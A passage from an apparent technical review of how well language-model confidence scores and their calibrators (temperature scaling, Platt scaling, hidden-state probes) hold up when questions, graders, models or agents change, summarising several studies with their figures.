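Grouping still leaves *Middlemarch* and *Silas Marner* in separate groups, because they are different answers. In *Why Don't You Know?*, Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters. They wrote 539 sets of three related questions: one with a single answer, one that asked for any of several valid answers, and one so vague that the model should ask what the user meant. They measured how much average answer quality improved as they discarded the answers with the lowest confidence, on a scale where 0 matches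 random discarding and 1 is ideal.

All 16 confidence methods did worse when questions had several valid answers. Averaged over five models, the score for semantic entropy, which groups answers by meaning, fell from 0.589 to 0.429. The score for plain sequence probability fell by about the same amount, from 0.580 to 0.417, so grouping by meaning gave almost no protection. The score for stated confidence fell the most, from 0.611 to 0.262.

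Vague questions caused the opposite error, false confidence, because models picked one reading and answered that. Mixing them with the clear single-answer questions reduced semantic entropy's result to 0.444. Part of that drop may reflect the grading rule, which counted only a request for clarification as correct. A grader that accepted any sensible reading would have marked some of the same replies as right. Real users' questions may well be vaguer than those in a benchmark, but the share of vague questions in this mix doesn't estimate the share in deployment, because Goloburda and colleagues had a language model write the vague versions.

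For questions with one right answer, grouping sampled answers by meaning can measure calibration without token probabilities. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) call their version of this method Sem-ECE in *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering*. They sample 50 answers to each question and use a language model to group them. The largest group supplies the answer to be graded, and its share of the samples is the confidence. They grade that answer against a reference and compute the ECE over all questions.

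The simplest version uses the same samples to choose the largest group and to measure its share, which makes the confidence too high when the leading answers are nearly tied. Suppose a model gives each of two answers half the time. In ten samples, one will usually be ahead by chance, and the larger group's share averages 0.62. Wang and colleagues' second version uses half of the samples to choose the answer and the other half to measure its share. The average is then 0.50, which is the true share.

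The held-out version is biased in the other direction, because the first half of the samples sometimes selects the less common answer. If the true split is 60 to 40, ten samples select the wrong group about 27 per cent of the time, with ties broken at random, and the average held-out share is 0.547. The simplest version averages 0.647 on ten samples, which is slightly closer to the true 0.60. The held-out bias is smaller only on the closest questions, where the true split is nearly even. Both biases vanish as the number of samples grows, but until then the version with the lower ECE is not always more accurate. When a model is overconfident, any estimate that lowers the confidence also lowers the ECE, and Wang and colleagues show that on moderately close questions the held-out ECE is lower but further from the true value.

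They tested five commercial models on three benchmarks. These are the results on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, with the held-out version in the last column:

| Model | Accuracy | ECE of stated confidence | Sem-ECE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.34 | 0.52 | 0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.48 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.61 | 0.38 | 0.17 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.23 | 0.61 | 0.35 |
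| Mistral Large | 0.26 | 0.60 | 0.51 |

The models answered nearly the same questions, so the table also indicates how changing models could affect a deployed system. If a developer switched from Gemini to Mistral, accuracy would fall by 35 percentage points and the calibration error of the agreement score would triple.

Sem-ECE relies on the judge to group answers correctly. It also treats agreement as confidence, although a model can give the same wrong answer every time. On SimpleQA, Claude's largest group held 83.5 per cent of the samples on average, but its accuracy was 48 per cent. Grouping does not solve the problem of questions with several right answers, so Sem-ECE has that problem too. A model that spread its answers over four Eliot novels would receive a confidence of 0.35 for *Middlemarch*, a correct answer, and Sem-ECE would count the gap as miscalibration.

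### Length and wording

Longer answers tend to have lower probabilities because an answer's probability is the product of its token probabilities. At 0.95 per token, a two-token answer scores 0.90 and a ten-token answer scores 0.60, whether or not they are correct. Averaging over tokens avoids this penalty, but confidence can still vary with length for other reasons.

Length can also bias the grader. ROUGE-L, a common automatic measure, compares an answer with a reference by the longest sequence of words they share in the same order. Its F1 version balances the share of the reference the answer covers against the share of the answer that matches. If the reference is "George Eliot", the answer "George Eliot" scores 1. "The novel was written by George Eliot" covers the whole reference, but only two of its seven words match, so its F1 is 0.44. Researchers often count an answer as correct if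 it scores at least 0.5, so this correct answer would be marked wrong.

The two biases can reinforce each other. The long sentence gets a low probability and a failing grade, which makes the probability look like a good detector of errors. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, prove that grading errors unrelated to the confidence score only add noise and pull the AUROC towards 0.5. Errors that correlate with the score favour some methods over others.

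One study compared eight confidence methods under seven correctness functions, using four models and four question-answering datasets. The methods ranked differently depending on the correctness function. As a check, the study also used answer length alone as a confidence score. This score was competitive when correctness was graded by comparing words or text embeddings, but it came last when a language model graded the answers. Language-model judges were the least biased by length, and they agreed best with human labels on a set of 450 answers.

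Santilli and colleagues warn that a language model used both to grade answers and to supply their confidence scores may make the same errors in both roles. They recommend checking any language-model judge against human labels before using it on a new task.

Replacing the grader is a conditional shift for a calibrator under either definition of the input. Suppose short and long answers are both right 80 per cent of the time, but the old grader marked every long one wrong. A calibrator fitted to those grades would map the low scores of long answers to a confidence of 0. If the developer then switches to an accurate judge, the confidence for long answers will be 0.8 too low. A probe trained on the old grades could learn the same bias.

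A change in answer length can also come from the prompt. If the developer adds "answer in a full sentence" to every prompt, the instruction is part of the input, so this is strictly a covariate shift. But no calibration example contains the new instruction, so the calibration set can't be used to estimate how accuracy relates to the score when the instruction is present. If answers become longer because of a new model, the shift is covariate only when the input is defined to include the answer.

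Users and developers also phrase the same request in different ways. In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) kept each question fixed and reworded the instruction around it in ten ways, for example from "answer the question" to "provide an answer to the question". They tested ten confidence methods on 11 models. On two of their four datasets, SciQ and PopQA, the average standard deviation of confidence across rewordings was between 0.01 and 0.11, depending on the method. When they kept the prompt fixed and compared sampled answers with the same meaning, the average standard deviation was at most 0.08.

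These movements are small compared with the gaps of 0.2 or more that a changed mix of questions causes. However, the figures for reworded instructions include only rewordings that left the answer's meaning unchanged, and they measure spread but not direction. A new instruction that raised every score by 0.05 would introduce a systematic error into the calibrator's input, whereas random movements of the same size would partly cancel.

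Most methods' scores hardly changed when the meaning of the answer did. Xia and colleagues measured how much more scores differed between answers with different meanings than between equivalent answers. On PopQA, this gap was 0.25 for the model's probability that its answer was true, 0.20 for the sequence probability, 0.07 for stated confidence and zero for a probe that used only the question. Platt scaling reduced the gap for the sequence probability to 0.04, probably because it compressed the scores into a narrower range.

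Standard measures can fail to reveal this weakness. In a simulation by Xia and colleagues, a scorer that was given each question's exact difficulty but had no access to the answer had an ECE of 0.01 and an AUROC of 0.83. Such a scorer works while the model stays the same, but its scores don't change when the model starts giving different answers to the same questions. In the *Middlemarch* example, its confidence would stay at 0.80 after the higher sampling temperature had reduced the chance of a correct answer to 0.65.

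### Answers that are partly right

A paragraph or a report can be right in some places and wrong in others, so a single confidence number is ambiguous. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Long-form Generations from Large Language Models*, point out that 90 per cent confidence could mean a 90 per cent chance that the whole answer is right, or certainty that 90 per cent of it is right. The two readings diverge as answers get longer. If each claim in an answer has an independent 0.9 chance of being correct, the chance that the whole answer is correct is 0.35 for ten claims and 0.12 for twenty, while the expected share of correct claims stays at 0.9.

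Huang and colleagues therefore replaced the single number with a distribution over levels of correctness, such as ratings from 0 to 5, and measured calibration at each level. They obtained the distribution either by having the model rate its own answer repeatedly or by comparing the answer with other samples. Comparing samples gave the lower calibration error on questions that need long factual answers (0.18 against 0.29), but self-rating gave the lower error on news summaries (0.15 against 0.65). A developer who chose a method by testing it on one of these tasks could therefore have chosen the worse method for the other.

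Another approach gives each part of a long answer its own confidence. This usually requires a person or a language model to divide the text into claims and check each one, which introduces new errors. Amit and colleagues avoided these errors with SALT, a benchmark in which every task has exactly one correct long answer that a program can compute. The six main tasks include multiplying matrices, predicting the output of code, and writing the complementary letters of a DNA sequence. The smallest unit is a single item, such as one number in a matrix, and it counts as correct only if it matches the item at the same position in the true answer. The tasks contain about 55,000 such units, and Amit and colleagues tested 55 models.

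Errors tended to follow earlier errors. When 15 per cent of the preceding units were wrong, the next was right only about half the time. Some of this pattern could come from the marking, since one omitted item moves all later items out of position. A controlled experiment on the DNA task gives stronger evidence. Amit and colleagues changed earlier letters in the answer from right to wrong, or from wrong to right, and had the model regenerate a later letter. On average, adding errors lowered the chance that the later letter was right by 0.23, and correcting errors raised it by 0.12.

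When the answer so far was fully correct, the estimated chance that the next letter was right also fell as the text grew longer, from 0.92 at the start to about 0.23 at the longest lengths. Amit and colleagues did not vary length experimentally, so other differences may explain part of the drop.

A calibration set of long answers has fewer independent examples than graded parts. The DNA task supplies almost 29,000 graded letters, but they come from 300 answers, and the letters within an answer tend to be right or wrong together. The ECE of the raw average token probability also rose with position, from about 0.2 near the start of an answer to more than 0.5 near the end. A calibrator fitted on short answers would have no data for positions that occur only in longer ones.

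If users start to request longer answers, the result is covariate shift in the strict sense, because their prompts have changed. A new model that makes more early mistakes on the same prompts causes covariate shift only if the input includes the text already written. This distinction matters when a score is attached to a single unit of the answer, because two identical units with the same score can have different chances of being correct if one follows correct text and the other follows a string of errors.

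When Amit and colleagues compared units within the same answer, many models' confidence scores were not much better than guessing at identifying which units were wrong, with an AUROC between 0.45 and 0.7. Pooling units from different answers can hide this, because a score may separate easy answers from hard ones without identifying the errors in either. Confidence ranked whole lines, such as the rows of a matrix, more reliably than single items. A calibrator that replaced each score with the average accuracy of its bin gave the lowest ECE but made the ranking worse.

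Amit and colleagues also checked whether the confidence scores that did best on SALT did best on other tasks. The scores' rankings on competition maths problems matched those for whole lines in SALT fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.68 when judged by AUROC and 0.74 by ECE. The match with MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions, was weak, and both results depended on the type of calibrator. Because the researchers fitted a separate calibrator for each model, task and prompting style, the test does not measure how much accuracy a fitted calibrator loses on another task.

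## Calibrators moved from one task to another: measured losses

Researchers measure how much worse a calibrator performs on a new task by fitting it on graded answers from one task and applying it unchanged to graded answers from another. Afrin and Shihab did this for 1,176 transfers. Their confidence scores came from judges, language models that read another model's answer and estimate the probability that it is correct. The results may differ when a model scores its own answers.

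### Eight tasks and thirteen judges

Two small models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B, each answered 40 items from each of eight benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Task | What counted as correct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K | Maths word problems | Same final number |
| MMLU | Multiple-choice knowledge | Same option letter |
| SQuAD | Finding an answer in a passage | Contains the reference answer or shares enough words with it |
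| BoolQ | Yes/no questions | Same answer |
| StrategyQA | Yes/no questions that take several steps | Same answer |
| HumanEval | Writing code | Passes the official tests |
| TruthfulQA | Questions that invite false answers | Shares enough words with the reference; a small model decides borderline cases |
| SAMSum | Summarising chats | Shares enough words with the reference; a small model decides borderline cases |

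The grading rule often changes along with the questions, so a loss can't be traced to the questions alone. The grades for summaries are the least reliable, because about 65 per cent of the SAMSum items were borderline and Qwen2.5-1.5B, the small model that decided them, had also written the main set of answers.

Eight open models with 1.1 to 7 billion parameters were the primary judges. Afrin and Shihab later added four judges with 7 to 9 billion parameters and one commercial model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each judge received the question, the reference answer and the model's answer, and had to return a single number from 0 to 1. A judge in deployment would usually have no reference answer. The prompt included only the first 400 characters of the question and the first 300 of the answer, so it contained only the beginning of a long program.

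Afrin and Shihab split the 40 items of each benchmark into 24 and 16. They fitted the calibrators on the source benchmark's 24 items, tested them on the target's 24, and kept the target's other 16 for audits, such as estimating accuracy. The eight benchmarks form 56 ordered pairs. There were 448 transfers with the primary judges on Qwen's answers and another 448 on Llama's, plus 224 with the four larger judges and 56 with Claude.

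With 24 test items, one answer changes accuracy by about four percentage points, so a single transfer is weak evidence. Averages over many transfers vary less, but the transfers reuse the same few items. To allow for this, Afrin and Shihab computed their intervals by resampling whole judges and whole benchmarks.

### Most calibrators helped on average and often did harm

These are the results for the 448 transfers on Qwen's answers. A negative change in the Brier score is an improvement over the judge's raw score, and a transfer counts as harmful if the Brier score rose. Beta calibration is similar to Platt scaling but has three parameters instead of two.

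| Calibrator | Change in Brier score | 95% interval | ECE | Harmful transfers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | – | 0.393 | – |
| Temperature scaling | −0.147 | −0.231 to −0.081 | 0.281 | 13% |
| Platt scaling | −0.052 | −0.149 to +0.005 | 0.371 | 34% |
| Beta calibration | −0.046 | −0.143 to +0.011 | 0.375 | 34% |
| Isotonic regression | −0.078 | −0.198 to −0.009 | 0.349 | 33% |

The raw scores were easy to improve on, since their average Brier score was 0.414 and a constant confidence of 0.5 scores 0.25 on any set of answers. Temperature scaling, the best of these calibrators, lowered the average to 0.267, which is still slightly worse than the constant. Much of its benefit probably came from making extreme scores less extreme.

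Temperature scaling also did best on Llama's answers. It changed the Brier score by −0.143 and did harm in 8 per cent of transfers, compared with −0.058 and 24 per cent for Platt scaling. Afrin and Shihab repeated the main analysis with ten different splits of the items. The average change ranged from −0.168 to −0.125 for temperature scaling and from −0.060 to −0.019 for Platt scaling, so the table's −0.052 for Platt scaling is near the favourable end of its range.

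On average, Platt scaling made the stronger judges' Brier scores worse. The four larger open models started from a better raw score, 0.299, and Platt scaling fitted on another benchmark raised it by 0.018, doing harm in 55 per cent of transfers. Claude started from 0.232, and Platt scaling raised that by 0.052. A likely reason is that even a badly matched correction can improve very poor scores, but not good ones. Claude is only one judge, and Afrin and Shihab call the trend suggestive. Still, the trend is a reason not to expect a calibrator to give a strong model the average gains in the table.

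### Why one parameter travels best

Platt scaling includes a shift term that can reflect the share of correct answers in the source task, and that share varies a lot between tasks. Temperature scaling has no shift term, so it can't move a score from one side of 0.5 to the other.

Suppose a judge gives every answer a score of 0.9. In the source, 20 per cent of the answers are correct, and in the target 80 per cent are. Platt scaling learns to output 0.2. Temperature scaling gets as close as it can, which is just above 0.5. In the opposite move, from a source with 80 per cent correct to a target with 20 per cent, both calibrators learn to output 0.8. The expected Brier scores on the target are:

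| Move | Raw score | Temperature scaling | Platt scaling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| From 20% correct to 80% correct | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| From 80% correct to 20% correct | 0.65 | 0.52 | 0.52 |

Temperature scaling and Platt scaling help equally when the target task is harder than the source. When the target is easier, both do harm, but Platt scaling does over four times as much. A temperature above 1 adds at most 0.25 to an answer's squared error, because it only moves the score towards 0.5. Platt scaling can add almost 1, because it can turn a confident correct score into a confident wrong one.

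Temperature scaling is also harder to overfit because it has only one parameter. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) compares calibrators on 1,065 items, fitting them separately for each type of decision. Its model makes set types of decisions rather than writing free text. Average ECE was higher on new items than on the fitted ones by 0.108 for isotonic regression and 0.043 for Platt scaling, but almost the same for temperature scaling. Afrin and Shihab's calibrators were prone to overfitting because each fit used only 24 items. But overfitting can't be the whole explanation, since isotonic regression is the most flexible of the four methods and still did better than Platt scaling in their transfers.

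Temperature scaling can also worsen calibration, as in *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon*, where using one temperature for all items raised the overall ECE from 0.073 to 0.173. The best multiplier was 4.20 for one type of decision and 0.75 for another, so the shared value of 2.43 fit neither well.

A temperature fitted on one dataset can also be wrong for another. In *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested four chat models on multiple-choice questions, using temperatures fitted on a different dataset. These temperatures lowered ECE from 0.112 to 0.061 for OLMo-2 and from 0.335 to 0.274 for Mistral, but raised it from 0.178 to 0.251 for Llama-3.1 and from 0.058 to 0.095 for Vicuna. Temperatures fitted on the same kind of questions gave an ECE below 0.06 for all four models.

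### The answering model's own probabilities

Ma and colleagues moved calibrators for a model's own confidence, taken from the token probabilities of its final answer. They used GSM8K and the harder GSMHard, and two models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B. Both benchmarks contain maths word problems with a numerical answer, so these moves are much smaller than one from maths to summaries. The changes in ECE, compared with no calibrator, were:

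| Fitted on | Applied to | Isotonic regression | Temperature scaling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama, GSM8K | Llama, GSMHard | −0.209 | −0.083 |
| Llama, GSMHard | Llama, GSM8K | +0.189 | +0.213 |
| Qwen, GSM8K | Qwen, GSMHard | −0.034 | −0.054 |
| Qwen, GSMHard | Qwen, GSM8K | +0.242 | −0.011 |
| Llama, GSM8K | Qwen, GSM8K | −0.003 | −0.002 |
| Qwen, GSM8K | Llama, GSM8K | +0.458 | +0.658 |

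Moving a calibrator from the easier benchmark to the harder one helped, but three of the four results in the other direction were harmful. This matches the example above. Llama answered 82 per cent of GSM8K correctly and 35 per cent of GSMHard, so a calibrator fitted on GSMHard gives confidence estimates that are far too low on GSM8K. Even the helpful moves achieved only part of the possible improvement. Isotonic regression fitted on GSM8K left Llama's ECE on GSMHard at about 0.41, compared with 0.064 when Ma and colleagues fitted it on GSMHard.

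The largest loss came from a change of model. On GSM8K, the temperature was 3.90 for Qwen and 1.82 for Llama. Using Qwen's temperature raised Llama's ECE from 0.166 to 0.824. The new ECE equals Llama's accuracy, as it would if nearly every confidence had dropped to zero. Confidence can fall that far because Ma and colleagues applied the temperature at the token level, where a high value spreads probability over a vocabulary of many thousands. The confidence floor of one half that limits the damage in Afrin and Shihab's transfers does not apply there.

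### Better probabilities and worse decisions

A lower Brier score does not guarantee better decisions at a fixed threshold. Afrin and Shihab tested a rule that accepts an answer if its confidence is at least 0.5 and otherwise passes it on, with a penalty of 0.5. For each primary judge and benchmark, they fitted Platt scaling on the other seven benchmarks pooled. Calibration raised the average penalty from 0.507 to 0.728 and reduced the share of answers accepted from 74 to 37 per cent, because it pushed many scores below the threshold.

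Rejecting every answer would have given a loss of 0.5, so the raw scores were already useless for this rule. The size of the increase is hard to interpret. If the penalty for accepting a wrong answer were 1, the loss with 37 per cent of answers accepted could not exceed 0.685 (0.63 × 0.5 + 0.37), so the reported figure must include a higher penalty for wrong answers or some additional penalty.

An increasing calibrator keeps the answers in the same order, so a developer could restore the old decisions by moving the threshold along with the scores. But the developer would then lose the main convenience of a calibrated probability, which is that a threshold based on the relative harm of each kind of error should work without adjustment.

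Very small changes in confidence scores can greatly change how many answers pass a threshold. In *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?*, Dey, Kumar and colleagues (2026) adapted a calibrator for a Qwen model to harder maths problems and accepted answers with a confidence of at least 0.9. The highest score fell from 0.900015 to 0.899516, so the share of answers accepted fell from 73 per cent to zero.

### Predictors of success moved to new agents

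Calibrators are also used on new systems doing familiar tasks. An agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, and a run can be long and expensive. A developer can save money by training a predictor to estimate the outcome from the steps so far and stop the run once the outcome seems clear. *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents* (Cao, 2026) tests whether such a predictor's confidence remains reliable for agents it was not trained on.

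The main data were 4,989 runs by ten agents on the same 500 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. Cao trained the predictor on nine agents, calibrated it with Platt scaling and applied it to the tenth, then repeated this for each agent. One part of the predictor estimated the chance of success and another the chance of failure. A run stopped when either estimate reached 0.95.

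The predictor stopped 2,822 runs early. Its average confidence was 0.019 too high for predictions of success and 0.106 too high for predictions of failure. Much of the second gap comes from one agent, gemini-3-pro, which succeeded in every test run, although the predictor forecast failure for 25 of them. Without those 25, the gap would be about 0.04.

Although the average error for successes was small, the error for gpt-5-mini was large. The predictor stopped 235 gpt-5-mini runs as successes with an average confidence of 0.97, but only 78 per cent succeeded, a gap of 0.186. A help desk with a 95 per cent threshold would have expected at most one error in twenty and got more than one in five. For claude-opus-4.6, confidence in failure was 0.111 too high, although that figure is based on only 41 decisions.

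The gap may arise because gpt-5-mini succeeds less often than the agents in the training data. Cao adjusted for this using the agent's true success rate, which a developer would not know in advance, but a gap of 0.142 remained. Cao then trained predictors on eight agents at a time and applied each predictor to the two remaining agents. After the same adjustment, gpt-5-mini's gap was positive in all nine pairings that included it, with a median of 0.138. Raising the threshold from 0.90 to 0.975 increased the median gap from 0.113 to 0.170.

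Most agents did not have errors this large. In the typical pair, the two agents' adjusted gaps differed by 0.018 for successes and 0.039 for failures, both below the 0.05 that Cao had set in advance as evidence of a broad problem. The two large errors did not replicate on TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks. Cao could not measure the error for gpt-5-mini because the predictor never reached 0.95 confidence in that agent's success, and the gap for claude-opus-4.6 was 0.062, with an interval that included zero. The evidence supports checking each new agent separately, but it doesn't show that transfer usually fails.

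As with any change of model, the type of shift depends on whether the input is defined as the task alone or as the task and the record of the run. Cao's test can't distinguish errors in the predictor from errors in its calibrator, and it did not include any remedy.

### Benchmark pairs as a stand-in for deployment

Nearly all this evidence comes from pairs of benchmarks or from a change of agent on one benchmark. The benchmark pairs may exaggerate the loss in deployment, because a deployed service rarely switches overnight from maths problems to chat summaries. It is more likely that some kinds of question become more common and others less so. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) also reports that calibrators for agents transferred best between tasks that call for similar kinds of thinking.

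In other ways, benchmarks are easier than real use. Their questions are mostly clear and self-contained, and they come with reference answers. Ma and colleagues point out that deployments may involve long contexts, many-turn conversations and outside documents, and that how these affect confidence from token probabilities is still unknown. The benchmark results could therefore overstate or understate the calibration loss in any given service.

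*Confidence-Based Response Abstinence* (Huang, Datla and colleagues, 2025), from the bank Capital One, is the closest work on real traffic. Huang and colleagues studied a system that answers questions from customer-support staff using internal documents. They sampled answers that staff had rated good or bad, had experts grade them, and trained a model to predict correctness. Showing only answers with a confidence of at least 0.5 raised the share of correct answers from 90 to 95 per cent and hid 30 per cent of all answers. They report no ECE and no test on a later period or a different group of users. Their sample was also balanced across ratings, products and lines of business, so it may not match the mix of questions staff normally ask.

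No published study appears to have fitted a calibrator on user questions logged in one period and measured its calibration on questions from a later one. We therefore don't know how large the loss typically is in a working service, how quickly it builds up, or whether temperature scaling keeps its advantage when the change is gradual. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) recommends grading a small sample from each new system or time period before reusing a judge's calibration, which would begin to answer these questions.

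## Probes that read confidence from a model's internal states

The calibrators in those transfers each took one number as input. A probe takes thousands of numbers from the model's internal states as the model processes its answer, and is trained on graded answers to combine them into a confidence score. These numbers contain information that token probabilities leave out, but they also give the probe more ways to fit patterns specific to its training data.

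### How a probe is built

A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and each layer represents every token as a list of numbers called a hidden state. Mistral-7B, for example, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each hidden state. To build a probe, a developer chooses a layer and either averages the hidden states of an answer's tokens or keeps only the last token's. A grader labels a set of answers as correct or incorrect, and the developer trains a classifier to predict those labels from the averaged or last hidden states.

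Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Signals to Transfer*, mostly use a linear classifier. It standardises each number h_j with the mean μ_j and standard deviation s_j of the training data, then passes a weighted sum through the sigmoid function:

z_j = (h_j − μ_j) / s_j

p = σ(w₁z₁ + … + w_d z_d + b)

The probe's output p lies between 0 and 1, but it may not be calibrated, even when the inputs haven't shifted. Probes on averaged hidden states had a mean AUROC of 0.83 on new questions from their own benchmark, but a mean ECE of 0.23, across five models and seven benchmarks. Each probe had thousands of weights and no more than about 1,000 training answers, so overfitting is a likely cause of the poor calibration. A developer who wants calibrated probabilities would therefore fit a calibrator to the probe's output, using a separate set of graded answers.

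Transfer has been a problem since the method was introduced. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022) trained models to estimate P(IK), where IK stands for "I know". This is the probability that the model can answer a question, estimated before it proposes an answer. The estimates partly carried over to new tasks but were poorly calibrated there. Most later studies of probes under shift measure only how well the scores rank answers.

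### How the training task gets into the probe

Hidden states also encode the topic, the format and the kind of task, and a classifier will use any of these that help predict the labels. Suppose a developer trains a probe on equal numbers of yes/no questions, 90 per cent of which the model gets right, and open questions, 40 per cent of which it gets right. A probe that detects only the format can output 0.9 for yes/no questions and 0.4 for open ones. It is perfectly calibrated on this mix and has an AUROC of 0.77, although its scores don't separate right answers from wrong ones within either format. If users send harder yes/no questions, half of which the model gets wrong, the probe still outputs 0.9.

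Hidden states appear to separate tasks in this way. Ha and Vo (2025), in *Toward Better Generalisation in Uncertainty Estimators*, plotted the main directions of variation in the hidden states of two models on six datasets. Factual questions and reading comprehension lay closer to each other than to commonsense reasoning, and probes transferred better between those two tasks.

Standardisation can cause a further calibration error. The means μ_j come from the training data, so if deployment inputs have different average hidden states, the weighted sum can shift for every answer. A shift of +1 raises an output of 0.50 to 0.73 and one of 0.80 to 0.92. The ranking stays the same, so AUROC would not reveal the error.

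### Five degrees of shift

Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, built a test suite called ProbeDrift and trained over 2,000 probes. They tested the probes on three datasets with short answers, averaging 2 words, and three with longer ones, averaging 37 words. For each test dataset, they drew the training data from five sources, always with 1,800 examples in total. For the trivia questions of TriviaQA, the sources were:

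- TriviaQA itself
- nine other datasets, with 200 examples from each
- one other question-answering dataset, on medicine
- three datasets of summaries
- one dataset of chat summaries

Like Goloburda and colleagues, they tracked average answer quality as they discarded the least confident answers. The prediction-rejection ratio (PRR) compares the area under the resulting curve with the areas for random and ideal discarding:

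PRR = (area for the score − area for random order) / (area for ideal order − area for random order)

An ideal ranking has a PRR of 1, a random one has 0, and a negative value means worse answers tend to get higher confidence. Suppose a score ranks four answers, from most to least confident, as right, wrong, right, wrong. The share of right answers is 0.5 among all four, 0.667 among the top three, 0.5 among the top two and 1 for the top one. These shares average 0.667, compared with 0.792 for the ideal order and 0.5 for random order, so the PRR is (0.667 − 0.5) / (0.792 − 0.5), or 0.57. PRR depends only on the order of the scores, so it measures ranking and not calibration.

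The main probe was a small neural network that read the middle layer, averaged over the answer's tokens. As the correctness function, Stacey and colleagues used AlignScore, a model that rates how well an answer agrees with the reference. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B, with the probability of the whole answer as a comparison:

| Source of the probe's training data | PRR, short answers | PRR, long answers |
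| --- | --- | --- |
| The test dataset | 0.63 | 0.32 |
| Nine other datasets | 0.46 | 0.03 |
| One other dataset, same task | 0.26 | 0.07 |
| Several datasets, different task | 0.35 | 0.12 |
| One dataset, different task | 0.32 | 0.04 |
| No training (sequence probability) | 0.57 | −0.01 |

On short answers, the probe beat sequence probability by 0.06 when the training and test data matched, but trailed it by between 0.11 and 0.31 when they differed. With Gemma-2-9B, the probe trailed even when the data matched, scoring 0.58 against 0.64, and the gap grew to between 0.29 and 0.53 when the data differed. Stacey and colleagues also tested ten other trained methods on Llama, including some that combined a probe with sequence probability. Only one of them beat sequence probability under any shift, scoring 0.59 against 0.57 in the mildest setting.

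Sequence probability uses no training data, so its PRR is the same in every row. A calibrator fitted to it may still transfer poorly. The PRR of sequence probability varied from 0.45 to 0.69 across the three short-answer datasets, and calibrators fitted to token probabilities did badly in some of Ma and colleagues' transfers.

The losses in the table do not grow steadily from row to row. Training on several datasets from a different task worked better than training on one dataset from the same task, perhaps because the larger set was more varied. Stacey and colleagues acknowledge that their degrees of shift mix several factors, since a new task usually also changes the subject, difficulty and answer length.

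The table comes from one training run per probe. When training was repeated five times on a subset of three datasets, the average PRR was 0.31 with the other datasets as the source and 0.22 with a different task, compared with 0.36 and 0.30 in the original run, so the true losses may be somewhat larger. Four times as many examples of the same kind raised the original figures only to 0.40 and 0.32.

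Linear probes still did well when trained and tested on the same dataset, so the hidden states still contained information about correctness. But the relationship between the two changed from one dataset to another. This can happen under pure covariate shift, because the probe's weights suit only the inputs it was trained on.

### Layer, pooling and grader

Some design choices hardly matter on the training benchmark but make a large difference elsewhere. Stacey and colleagues varied the layer and the pooling for six models on two short-answer datasets and one long-answer dataset. The average PRRs were:

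| Probe | Same dataset | Other datasets | Different task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Middle layer, average of answer tokens | 0.59 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| Final layer, average of answer tokens | 0.55 | 0.21 | 0.05 |
| Middle layer, last answer token | 0.57 | 0.27 | 0.08 |

These probes differ by at most 0.04 on the training benchmark, so a developer who compared them there might pick any of them. On a different task, the first probe's lead grows to 0.12–0.15. The middle layer was not best for every model, since a small Qwen model did better with somewhat later layers. The type of neural network made little difference to robustness.

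The choice of grader mattered most for long answers. On PubmedQA, a set of questions about medical research, Stacey and colleagues trained probes for Llama-3.1-8B on labels from either AlignScore or GPT-5 acting as judge, then tested each probe under both graders:

| Training labels | Test grader | Same dataset | Other datasets | Different task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlignScore | AlignScore | 0.39 | 0.04 | 0.19 |
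| AlignScore | GPT-5 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.06 |
| GPT-5 | AlignScore | −0.08 | −0.11 | 0.13 |
| GPT-5 | GPT-5 | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.46 |

The PRR of −0.08 is for a probe trained and tested on questions from the same dataset. Changing the grader alone lowered the PRR from 0.69 to slightly below chance, with no shift in the inputs. On short answers, probes trained on the two kinds of label did about equally well under AlignScore.

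With GPT-5 as the grader throughout, a probe trained on a different task still had a PRR of 0.46 on PubmedQA. The near-zero results for long answers in the main table therefore depend partly on using AlignScore as the grader. AlignScore gave low ratings to replies that said only "yes" or "no", so a probe trained on its labels may partly detect how much the model elaborated. In a check on only 50 pairs of news summaries, GPT-5 matched a human's preferences better than AlignScore did, but the error ranges overlapped.

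### Falling back on sequence probability

Sequence probability ranks short answers well on unfamiliar data, so Stacey and colleagues proposed using the probe only near its training data. They measure how far away an input is with the Mahalanobis distance, which can also serve as an alarm for shift. For a hidden state h and training data with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, it is

D = √((h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)).

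The matrix Σ⁻¹ scales the distance by the spread of the training data, so a step in a direction where the training examples vary little counts for more. Next, the method ranks the new input's distance among those of the training examples. The result is R, which is near 0 for the most typical inputs and near 1 for the most distant. The final score is a weighted average of two ranks, one from the probe and one from sequence probability, with these weights:

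Weight on sequence probability = R + 0.5 if R ≤ 0.5, and 1 otherwise

Weight on the probe = 1 − weight on sequence probability

For an input with R = 0.2, sequence probability gets a weight of 0.7 and the probe gets 0.3. The probe gets no weight when R is 0.5 or higher. If new inputs resemble the training data, R is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the probe's average weight is only one eighth.

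On short answers from Llama, the combination had a PRR of 0.66 on the training dataset, slightly better than either score alone, and 0.61 when the training data came from the nine other datasets. Under the three larger shifts, it scored 0.57, the same as sequence probability. For Gemma, the combination did slightly worse than sequence probability in the nine-dataset setting (0.61 against 0.64).

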